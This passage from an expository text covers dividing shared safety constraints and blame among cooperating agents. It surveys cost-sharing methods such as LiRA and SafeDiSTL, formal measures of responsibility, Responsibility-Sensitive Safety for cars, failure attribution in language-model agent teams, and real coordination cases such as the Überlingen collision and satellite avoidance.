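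Giving each agent its own multiplier doesn't solve the problem. Multipliers that start equal and respond to the same total cost stay equal, as they did in one of Cao and colleagues' four tasks.

The equilibrium-selection theorem states that each set of positive shares leads to exactly one normalised equilibrium. A small change in the shares moves this equilibrium smoothly and keeps every fully used limit fully used, with the total cost exactly at the budget. Total reward can change, however, and if its slope with respect to the shares is non-zero, some nearby division earns more at the same cost.

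The theorem requires each agent's payoff to be concave in its own choice and the shared costs to be convex. Some joint choice must stay strictly below every limit, and the same limits must remain fully used throughout. The agents' weighted payoffs must also be strongly monotone, which roughly means that each agent's own choice affects its incentives more than the others' choices do. Cao and colleagues note that deep neural networks violate these conditions.

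A simple case based on one of the paper's examples satisfies these conditions. Two agents each want 3 units of a resource but may use only 4 in total, and each loses half the square of what it gives up. Together they must give up 2 units, and an agent with share $\rho_i$ of that reduction gives up $2\rho_i$. Equal shares cause a total loss of 1, while a split of 75% and 25% causes a loss of 1.25. If the designer counts agent 1's loss three times as heavily, the best shares are 25% for agent 1 and 75% for agent 2. The weighted loss is then 1.5, compared with 2 for equal shares. Total use is 4 units in every case.

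With neural networks, LiRA finds the shares by trial. It copies the current agents several times, trains each copy briefly under the proposed shares, and measures the total reward the copies earn. It uses these rewards to estimate how to improve the shares, accounting for how new shares change the agents' behavior and therefore the data they learn from next. It then discards the copies and trains the real agents under the improved shares. In the building task below, LiRA trains eight copies for two updates each before every ten updates of the real agents.

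Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with equal shares on four simulated tasks. They trained each method six times for driving and three times for the other tasks:

| Task | Agents | Total reward, equal shares and LiRA | Cost, equal shares and LiRA | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling buildings (CityLearn) | 3 | −16,870 and −14,510 | 28.44 and 28.73 | 28.76 |
| Managing stock (MABIM), first limit | 400 | −596 million and −591 million | 21.5 million and 21.3 million | 20.4 million |
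| Managing stock, second limit | 400 | as above | 27,700 and 28,700 | 32,700 |
| Harvesting a common resource (Harvest) | 7 | 42.7 and 50.3 | 33.2 and 36.8 | 68 |
| Driving (MetaDrive) | 4 | 49.7 and 64.3 | 1.02 and 0.89 | 1.00 |

LiRA had the highest average reward in every task, and its largest gain, 29%, was in driving. In the harvesting task, it used more of the budget than the other method, but neither came close to exhausting it. In the stock task, both methods exceeded the first limit.

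The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. In all four tasks, LiRA's gain over equal shares is smaller than the standard deviation across the equal-shares runs. LiRA's average costs for cooling and driving were within budget, but the spread of the results implies that at least one training run went over budget in each. The cooling result also depends on the settings. When Cao and colleagues tried six nearby settings on the same three random seeds, all six exceeded the budget on average, and three earned less than equal shares did.

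In one cooling run, two of the three buildings tended to be too cold and the third too warm. LiRA gave the cold buildings shares of 39.5% and 38.7% and the warm one 21.8%. All three used less electricity, and comfort improved in the cold buildings and hardly changed in the warm one. The buildings with the largest shares therefore benefited from the penalty. A well-trained controller would not have overcooled its building, so some of the gain in this run came from correcting poor training.

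### Dividing the budget instead of the penalty

A designer can also give each robot its own cost budget and its own multiplier. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this for two four-legged robots carrying a long object. A larger budget lets a robot make larger changes to its behaviour during training, which can turn it into the leader. To set the first robot's budget, the program tries different values, uses the recent results to fit a statistical model of how the budget affects the team's performance, and next tries the value with the greatest expected improvement.

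In 30 simulated trials at a narrow gate, robots trained with the learned split always arrived without a collision. With an equal split, they arrived in 53% of trials and collided in only two. The learned split was not enough by itself, since the team arrived in only 7% of trials when Lei and colleagues combined it with MACPO. They also showed real robots passing through a gate, a corridor with a corner and a field of obstacles, but did not report repeated real-world trials.

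### Charging the agents with the most influence

SafeDiSTL, which Zheng and colleagues illustrate with three robots carrying a payload, divides the team's penalty according to each robot's influence on the violation. The payload must never touch an obstacle, so the safety margin of a run is the payload's smallest clearance. If the payload overlaps the forbidden zone, the penalty for the run is the deepest overlap. The penalty grows only when the overlap reaches a new maximum, so overlaps of 2, 5 and 3 centimetres in successive steps add 2, 3 and 0 to it.

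To divide a charge, the program calculates how much a small change in each robot's action at that moment would have changed the margin of the whole run. It does this by differentiating through a simulation, so it also captures delayed effects. If $z_i$ is the size of robot $i$'s effect and $\Delta c$ is the new charge, the robot's own charge is

$$\tilde c_i=N\,\Delta c\,\frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}$$

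Suppose the charge is 3 and the effects of the three robots are 6, 1 and 1. The first robot is charged 6.75 and the others 1.125 each. The average charge remains 3, and the multiplier $\lambda$ still responds to the undivided cost. The robot that can steer the payload around the obstacle now has a strong incentive to do so.

Zheng and colleagues trained each method six times on three simulated tasks. In transport, three robots pushed a package around obstacles. In navigation, four agents had to stay close enough to communicate. In traffic control, six regions sent vehicles through a central area with limited capacity. A safe success is a run that reaches the goal without breaking the shared limit.

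| Measure | SafeDiSTL | Same cost with equal charges | Better of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle: safe successes | 35.6% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Transport, two obstacles: safe successes | 16.2% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Transport, three obstacles: safe successes | 3.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Navigation: safe successes | 43.9% | 2.6% | 32.8% |
| Traffic: trips relative to a team without a limit | 71% | 79% | 48% |

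With one obstacle, equal charges kept the payload clear in 74% of runs, not far below SafeDiSTL's 82%, but the team almost never reached the goal. Dividing the charge mainly allowed the robots to make progress. Adjusting the multiplier differently raised the result for equal charges to 5.6%, still far below 35.6%.

Charging agents by influence did not help in every test. In traffic, the team with equal charges completed more trips and spent almost as little time above the limit. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL kept the payload clear in 17% of runs, while the team with equal charges did so in 62% but never reached the goal safely.

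The formula uses only the size of an agent's effect, not its direction. A robot that pushes the payload away from the obstacle can therefore receive the same charge as one that pushes towards it. The method also has to calculate derivatives through a simulation, which is difficult when there are many contacts between objects. Zheng and colleagues leave the problem of direction to future work, and they have not tested the method on real robots.

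### Least sacrifice or greatest influence?

LiRA and SafeDiSTL both multiply the shared penalty by an agent's share and the number of agents. LiRA searches for the shares that lead to the highest total reward and uses the same ones in every state, while SafeDiSTL recalculates them at every step according to which agents could have changed the violation most.

The two aims can conflict. Suppose one unit of effort by robot A reduces a violation by 3 and lowers A's reward by 6, while one unit by robot B reduces the violation by 1 and lowers B's reward by 1. Robot A has three times the influence, so SafeDiSTL would give it 75% of the charge. But robot A would lose 6 in reward to reduce the violation by 3, while robot B would lose only 3, so total reward would fall least if robot B made the reduction.

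In an example by Cao and colleagues, two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package. Either can prevent a collision by yielding. If their actions affect the outcome equally, there is no reason based on influence to treat them differently, but total reward is higher if the robot with the urgent package goes first.

Dividing cost by each agent's influence is more useful when the team has one common reward, as in Zheng and colleagues' tasks, because there are no individual losses of reward to compare. This also avoids penalizing agents that could not have made any difference. But an agent may have great influence simply because of its position, so a large penalty in training does not mean that the agent would be at fault in an accident.

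### Fairness

The division with the highest total reward may place nearly the whole burden on one agent. Suppose ten agents must together give up 10 units of electricity. One agent loses 0.9 in reward for each unit it gives up, and the others lose 1. The total loss is smallest, at 9, only when the first agent gives up all 10 units. If every agent gives up one unit, the total loss is 9.9. The team therefore reduces its loss by about 9% by making one agent give up ten times its equal share.

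This is less likely when each further unit does more harm than the one before, as in the example with squared losses, because spreading the burden then gives a better total. In their experiments, Cao and colleagues summed all agents' rewards with equal weights. They report results by agent for only one cooling run, in which no agent lost much, so the averages for the other tasks could hide large losses for some agents.

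A plain sum also assumes that one unit of reward means the same for every agent. If an owner multiplies an agent's reward by ten, that agent's losses count ten times as much, which tends to shift the burden to other agents. This may be harmless in a fleet with one owner, but separate owners would have a reason to inflate their agents' rewards.

LiRA lets a designer give some agents' rewards more weight in the total and set a minimum share of the penalty for every agent. Neither option directly limits how much an agent can lose. In a risk market, a designer can cap each agent's risk. A cap matters if people are on board, since the water tanker in Ono and Williams's simulation ran about 124 times the risk of the other aircraft. In the example with two drones, a cap of 0.6% would raise the total mission time from 16 to 17.5 minutes, still less than the 20 minutes with equal shares.

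## Who is to blame when a joint constraint is broken?

Dividing a limit among agents beforehand does not settle who is to blame if they exceed it. Courts often start with the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without that action. The test works in the 0/1 example, where it counts both actions as causes if both agents choose 1.

The but-for test fails when agents exceed a limit by more than any one of them drew. Suppose three agents share a supply with a limit of one unit, and each draws one unit. If any one of them had drawn nothing, the other two would still have exceeded the limit. None of the three is therefore a but-for cause, even though nobody else drew anything.

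The test also misses a cause that had a backup. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern ask instead whether the outcome would have depended on the agent's action if some other facts had been different. An agent whose action is a cause in this wider sense has a degree of responsibility of

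$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before its action becomes decisive. In the overdraw, one change is enough. If agent 2 had abstained, agent 1's draw would have decided whether the limit held. So $k=1$, and each agent has a degree of 1/2. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any other single vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Despite its name, this is a measure of blame after the event, not a responsibility share assigned beforehand.

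The three degrees in the overdraw add up to 1.5. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, gives shares that add up to 1. If the agents cancel their draws one at a time in random order, an agent's share of the blame is the probability that its cancellation brings the total within the limit. In the overdraw, the second cancellation always does this, and each agent is equally likely to be second, so each gets 1/3.

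The measures differ more when the agents draw different amounts. In the table, each agent can draw only its whole amount or nothing, and the limit is still one unit:

| Units drawn by agents 1, 2 and 3 | But-for causes | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | agents 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | none | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | none | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

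In the last row, the team cannot get within the limit unless agent 1 abstains. The Shapley value reflects this, but the degree of responsibility does not, because it depends only on the smallest number of changes needed to make an agent decisive.

Lawyers have their own fix for the but-for test, the NESS test, which counts an action as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with Halpern's account of causation. The draws of agents 1 and 2 together break the limit and neither does so alone, so both are causes, and the same reasoning makes agent 3 a cause. However, the test only classifies each action as a cause or not a cause.

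### What the agent could foresee

An agent may cause harm that it had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which averages an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

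Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also count what it would have cost to avoid the harm. They define the blameworthiness of an action $a$ as

$$\max_{a'}\ \delta_{a,a'}\cdot\frac{N-\max\{c(a')-c(a),\,0\}}{N}$$

Here $\delta_{a,a'}$ is how much more likely the harm was, by the agent's own estimate, under $a$ than under the alternative $a'$. The expected cost of an action is $c$, and $N$, which must exceed every action's cost, sets how far cost excuses the agent. (*CARGO* (2026), a training method for cooperative driving, likewise compares the risk of a car's action with that of a safer one.)

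In the overdraw, suppose agent 1 expected each of the others to draw with probability $q$, independently. Its own draw matters only if exactly one of them draws, so $\delta=2q(1-q)$. Suppose also that abstaining would have cost it 4 and that $N=10$:

| Expected chance that each other agent draws | Effect of agent 1's own draw | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
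| 100% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that expects the worst of the others thus escapes most of the blame. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the judge use the beliefs the agent should have had instead of its actual beliefs, as with a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018) adds that an agent is to blame only if it knew how to prevent the harm, because a preventive action may exist even when the agent does not know which action would work.

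Better beliefs don't help if everyone correctly expects the others to overdraw. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen whose lake loses all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. All of them overfish, and each is nearly blameless by the formula above because his own restraint would have changed nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first measure a group's blame by how much it could have reduced the probability of harm by coordinating, discounted for the burden of coordinating. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members.

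Suppose all three agents in the overdraw were certain to draw, and any two could have agreed to abstain at a total cost of 2. With $N=10$, every pair and the whole team have a blameworthiness of 0.8, while a single agent acting alone has none. Each agent's share of the blame is 0.27. If the agents had no means of communicating, the cost of coordinating would be prohibitive and their blame would be close to zero.

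Under this definition, even an agent that acted correctly can carry some blame. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a bill fails because five of seven committee members vote no. One member who voted no has a blameworthiness of 0.073. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. The definition's weak point is that it depends on the cost of coordination that never took place. Friedenberg and Halpern take this cost as an input because modelling all the ways a group might have coordinated may be too difficult.

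### Blame over a sequence of decisions

Friedenberg and Halpern's definition covers one action per agent. In a longer run, early actions change what later ones can achieve. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, therefore start from lost reward. For every group of agents, they calculate how much more the team would have earned if that group had acted as well as possible while the others kept their policies. They then compare five ways of turning these amounts into blame. If the overdraw costs the team 1 and abstaining costs nothing, the five methods give these results:

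| Method | Rule | Blame per agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | what the agent could have saved alone | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | as much blame as possible, but never more for any group than it could have saved | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | each group's possible saving, split among its relevant members and averaged over all groups | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Shapley value | average saving added by the agent, over all orders | 0.33 | 1 |
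| Banzhaf index | average saving added by the agent, over all groups of others | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Only the Shapley value always distributes exactly the loss that occurred, a property called efficiency. But it can give an agent more blame for doing better. Suppose robot 1 can either wait beside a heavy crate or deliver a small parcel, and robot 2, which should help move the crate, never comes. Moving the crate together would earn 10, and delivering the parcel earns 1. If robot 1 waits, the team earns nothing and the loss is 10, with 0.5 assigned to robot 1 and 9.5 to robot 2. If robot 1 delivers the parcel, the loss falls to 9, but robot 1's share rises to 4.5. The robots now share the loss equally because, with robot 1 away, the crate would not have been moved even if robot 2 had come.

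Triantafyllou and colleagues call a method of assigning blame performance-monotonic if an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the team, with the other agents' policies held fixed. They proved that no efficient method can be performance-monotonic if it also blames equal agents equally and assigns no blame to agents who could never have helped by changing their policy.

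If the parcel is worthless, the crate example shows why. When robot 1 waits, only robot 2's absence matters, so robot 1's blame must be 0. When robot 1 leaves with the parcel, both robots would have to act differently to meet the constraint, so each must get 5. The team earns nothing in either case, so performance monotonicity would forbid robot 1's blame from rising.

Average participation, a compromise devised by Triantafyllou and colleagues, never distributes more blame than the loss and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned. In a grid simulation, one agent, the overseer, could override another by incurring a penalty. Under average participation and marginal contribution, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index, the overseer received the least blame when its model of the other agent was correct.

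An investigator also has to estimate the agents' policies from limited data. In the same experiments, using a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame. The investigator can avoid this by assigning each agent the lowest blame implied by any plausible set of policies, but this leaves more of the loss unexplained as the uncertainty grows.

Agents also respond to one another, which makes it harder to say what would have happened otherwise. In an example from *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022), an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes the first. If the assassin had planned to use the second chance after missing the first, saving the victim would require one further change. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would then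 be 1/2, compared with 1 for an assassin with no second plan, so the more determined assassin would be less responsible. The 2022 method does not count an agent's own further misdeeds, so it gives both assassins a degree of 1.

In a second example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. An influential definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked against poison in the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. Under the 2022 definition, only the assassin is to blame, because only the assassin's action would have had to change to prevent the death. In simulated card games, such corrections changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with a maximum total change of 50% to 112% depending on the method.

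A bad decision can also cause harm through other agents' reactions or through the environment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these effects. In its simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. About 46% of the override's effect would have come through the later decisions of the clinician and the assistant, and 54% through the patient's condition. The method uses the Shapley value to divide the 46% between the two agents.

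These figures depend on a causal model. Several models can fit the same records but predict different outcomes if an agent had acted differently, so Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues need an extra assumption about how chance affects the outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the Shapley value for agents whose actions have random effects.

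### Fault by rule

A designer can avoid such reconstructions by setting rules of conduct in advance and blaming any agent that breaks them. If a contract had given the single unit of supply to agent 1, only agents 2 and 3 would be at fault for the overdraw, even though all three drew the same amount.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies this idea to cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while working at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

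$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right\}$$

The rear car drives at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to $a$. It must then brake at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder, while the front car may brake at up to $b_{\text{front}}$. The first three terms add up to the rear car's longest permitted stopping distance, and the last is the front car's shortest stopping distance.

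The argument that no collision occurs assumes that the cars start with a safe gap. If the gap shrinks to $d_{\min}$, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This prevents a collision because $d_{\min}$ allows for the slowest permitted response by the rear car and the hardest permitted braking by the front one. The same reasoning applies to every pair of cars in a lane, and further rules cover sideways distance and right of way. If all cars comply, none of them collides. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to verify this for motion along the lane.

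One objection is that the result depends heavily on the chosen values. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and must brake at 4. If the front car may brake at 8, the minimum distance is 79 metres. If it may brake only at 4, the minimum is 23 metres. A gap of 50 metres is therefore a fault under the first value but not the second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulation. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction, lists later work that calibrates the model on recorded driving and allows for errors in perception.

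The guarantee also fails if others break the rules. If the front car hits a wall and stops faster than its brakes would allow, a compliant car behind may still hit it. RSS answers this by guaranteeing only that a compliant car will not cause an accident. That could excuse a driver who does nothing to prevent an avoidable crash, so RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

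*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the logical consequences of RSS's rules cannot be derived because the rules are stated as equations of motion, so it restates them in a logic of obligations and permissions. Even with precise rules, a car is either at fault or not. If two cars both break a rule, RSS identifies both as at fault but does not divide responsibility for the damage between them.

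### Finding the fault in teams of language models

Teams of agents built on language models seldom have such precise rules, so developers look for the fault in the log of a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test whether a language model can do this for them. The dataset contains 184 failed runs, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which introduced a later method called CHIEF. Algorithms designed the team in 126 of the runs, and people designed it in the other 58.

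Human experts marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is a but-for test that corrects only one step. A failure like the overdraw has no decisive error in this sense, because two agents would have had to act differently to prevent it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises such single labels and collects judgements from several experts for each run.

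Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly halve the part of the log to search. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for finding the agent at fault and 14.2% for finding the step. Later methods improved on these results. *AgenTracer*, a small model trained on failures that its developers had replayed or deliberately induced, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18%. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported better step accuracy than CHIEF on both parts of Who&When. For every method it compared, finding the step remained much harder than finding the agent.

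*Who&When Pro* (2026) offers 12,326 failed runs with more certain labels. To make each one, it replayed the start of a successful run, injected an error, and kept the result only if the run then failed. However, an injected error can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. A simple word classifier that read each step in isolation found every error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. In nearly all these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the faulty step. Models trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

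A second dataset, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own. The table shows how often each method found the first faulty turn:

| Method | Injected errors | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier trained on a language model's internal states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
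| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The method with the best overall score is weak on natural failures, the kind developers need to diagnose. There were only 55 natural failures, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the table does not show what the newest models can do.

The closest existing task to assigning blame for a broken joint constraint is in Aegis, a dataset where a model must identify all the faulty agents in a conversation. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of cases. On a score that gives partial credit, it matched a rule that blames every agent.

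Judges may assign blame more accurately when they have access to more than the log. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges that had to decide whether an agent or a defective task had caused a failure in software engineering. The best judge, which could run code and tests, had an agreement with people of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This was close to the 0.93 agreement between people. Weaker judges tended to blame the task instead of the agent.

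### Repair, deterrence and compensation

Developers of language-model teams mostly use blame to find a change that will prevent the next failure. The easiest change may be to an agent that did nothing wrong. In the overdraw case, reprogramming any two agents would work, even if one of them was entitled to the unit. The shares of blame do not have to add up to a fixed total, and a wrong diagnosis mainly wastes time. A judge that is right about half the time can therefore be useful for repair, though it would be a poor basis for fines.

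A penalty deters an agent only if the agent can foresee how its choice will affect the penalty. A penalty based on the but-for test fails in the overdraw, because an agent that expects both others to draw expects no penalty for drawing too. A Shapley penalty would work there, since an agent that abstains pays nothing instead of a third, but it would also punish robot 1 for delivering the parcel. A fine for breaking a known rule does not depend on what the others do, but someone must be able to detect the breach.

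If the owners are to compensate for the damage, their shares must add up to it. If the overdraw causes damage of 90, each owner pays 30 under the Shapley value, while charging by degree of responsibility would collect a total of 135. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez (2016) applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which the harm from one party's act depended on earlier acts, and that the results fitted some earlier case law well.

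Courts may also hold several parties jointly and severally liable, which lets the victim recover the full 90 from any one of them. That party must then try to collect the others' shares, and bears whatever they cannot pay.

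## What do aircraft, satellites and vehicle fleets show in practice?

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) examines a mid-air collision under a German law that makes preventing future accidents the only purpose of an investigation and forbids investigators to assign blame or liability. Accident reports like this one can show which assumption failed when people and machines had to satisfy a coupled constraint, but not how often it would fail, because nobody investigates the many journeys on which the same weakness did no harm.

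### How TCAS decides who climbs

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last defence in case air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. According to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an onboard computer queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, radios that reply with data such as altitude. The computer estimates the time left by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed. At 10 nautical miles and a closing speed of 900 knots, that is 40 seconds. The system first warns the crew to look for traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend.

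In the simplest case, two aircraft can each climb or descend, but they must not both go the same way. As in the 0/1 example, separate permissions cannot allow every safe combination without also allowing unsafe ones. A designer could assign directions in advance for two particular aircraft, but not for thousands of aircraft when any two might meet. TCAS therefore assigns the directions during the encounter, by radio between the two aircraft.

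The first aircraft to identify the other as a threat uses the geometry of the encounter to choose whether to climb or descend. Once a second, it sends the other aircraft a restriction. If it is going to climb, for example, the other may choose only downward advisories. The other aircraft's computer checks for this message before choosing. Occasionally both computers choose at the same moment and pick the same direction. The aircraft whose transponder has the higher numerical address then reverses its choice, an arbitrary rule that removes the need to negotiate.

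TCAS relies on pilots to start the manoeuvre within five seconds and on the other aircraft not moving in a way that defeats the advisory. Under such assumptions, the FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, although it would also cause a few.

### Two safe plans over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio and radar:

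| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb, but the Tupolev crew is already starting to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
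| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

The exchange of messages worked, since the two TCAS computers chose opposite directions. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance of 7 nautical miles, but the BFU concluded that it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either plan would probably have kept the aircraft apart. Under the controller's plan, the Tupolev would descend and the Boeing would stay level, while under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would climb and the Boeing would descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

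Both crews had reason to think they were doing the right thing, because the rules did not make clear which plan took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, let pilots use their best judgement about an advisory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important protection. When the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

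In 2002, TCAS could already reverse an advisory, but only under strict conditions, and the BFU found that the encounter did not meet them. One condition was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Two aircraft descending together may never get that far apart.

Central enforcement had also lost several safeguards at once. Maintenance on the Zurich control system that night had disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, and had taken the main telephone system out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone. The second Zurich controller was resting, a practice the company had tolerated for years, so one man was working at two screens and was busy with a third aircraft.

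### What changed after the collision

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller says otherwise. The FAA booklet gives pilots the same rule, except when following the advisory would endanger the flight. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to an advisory must not issue a contrary instruction. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, notes that ICAO has since also given TCAS priority.

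Engineers also changed the system to cope better when a pilot breaks the rule. Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008, allows more reversals when two aircraft climb or descend together, including, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains, when one manoeuvres against its own advisory. The FAA traces the change to Überlingen and to a near miss in Japan in 2001, where pilots had also moved against their advisory. Two such cases within two years showed that it was unsafe to assume pilots would obey. Estimating how often they disobey would require records of all advisories, including those that ended harmlessly.

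ACAS X, the successor family to TCAS, replaces many of TCAS's handwritten rules with tables of advisories. Engineers compute these tables in advance by working backwards from possible collisions, much as a program builds a shield. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* introduced provisions for two versions, which became applicable in November 2022. ACAS Xa is for large commercial aircraft, and ACAS Xo adds modes for special operations such as parallel runways. ACAS Xa still exchanges coordination messages with TCAS, so aircraft with the old and new systems can coordinate advisories in opposite directions. Even with the better tables, aircraft must still coordinate and pilots must still follow the advisories.

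### Satellites without a right of way

Two satellites must also keep apart, but international law has no right-of-way rule for orbit and no controller can order an operator to move. Operators estimate the probability of a collision at each close approach and commonly consider a manoeuvre when that probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. If both operators move without telling each other, they may steer their satellites towards the same place.

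In September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a SpaceX Starlink satellite. The operators had exchanged emails a few days earlier, when the estimated collision probability was about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX had seen no need to move. The estimate then rose to more than 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later messages. The constraint held because ESA acted alone, and SpaceX's earlier answer gave ESA some assurance that the Starlink satellite would stay on course.

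Under a March 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way and NASA keeps its spacecraft on their expected paths. This is a contract in the sense used for shields. The two operators don't need to negotiate during an encounter, but the agreement binds only them.

Coordinating manoeuvres by email would be far too slow for today's constellations. SpaceX reported about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites in the six months to May 2025, nearly all calculated on board. The company moves its satellites at collision probabilities much lower than 1 in 10,000, which matters for a large fleet because small risks add up over many encounters.

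Automation also depends on knowing where the other satellite will be. In December 2025, a satellite from a Chinese launch passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. SpaceX vice president Michael Nicolls said that, as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of satellites already in orbit. The launch company, CAS Space, answered that it had checked its launch window for collisions and that the approach happened almost 48 hours after it released the satellites. It is unclear from their accounts who should have been exchanging orbital data by then.

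### Warehouse robots on one grid

At Ocado's grocery warehouse in Erith, London, robots collect goods from a grid. A central system directs their movements so that no two enter the same space, and the robots do not negotiate over who yields. In July 2021, three of them collided and started a fire. Ocado reported damage to less than 1% of the grid, but the whole site had to close and customers lost their orders.

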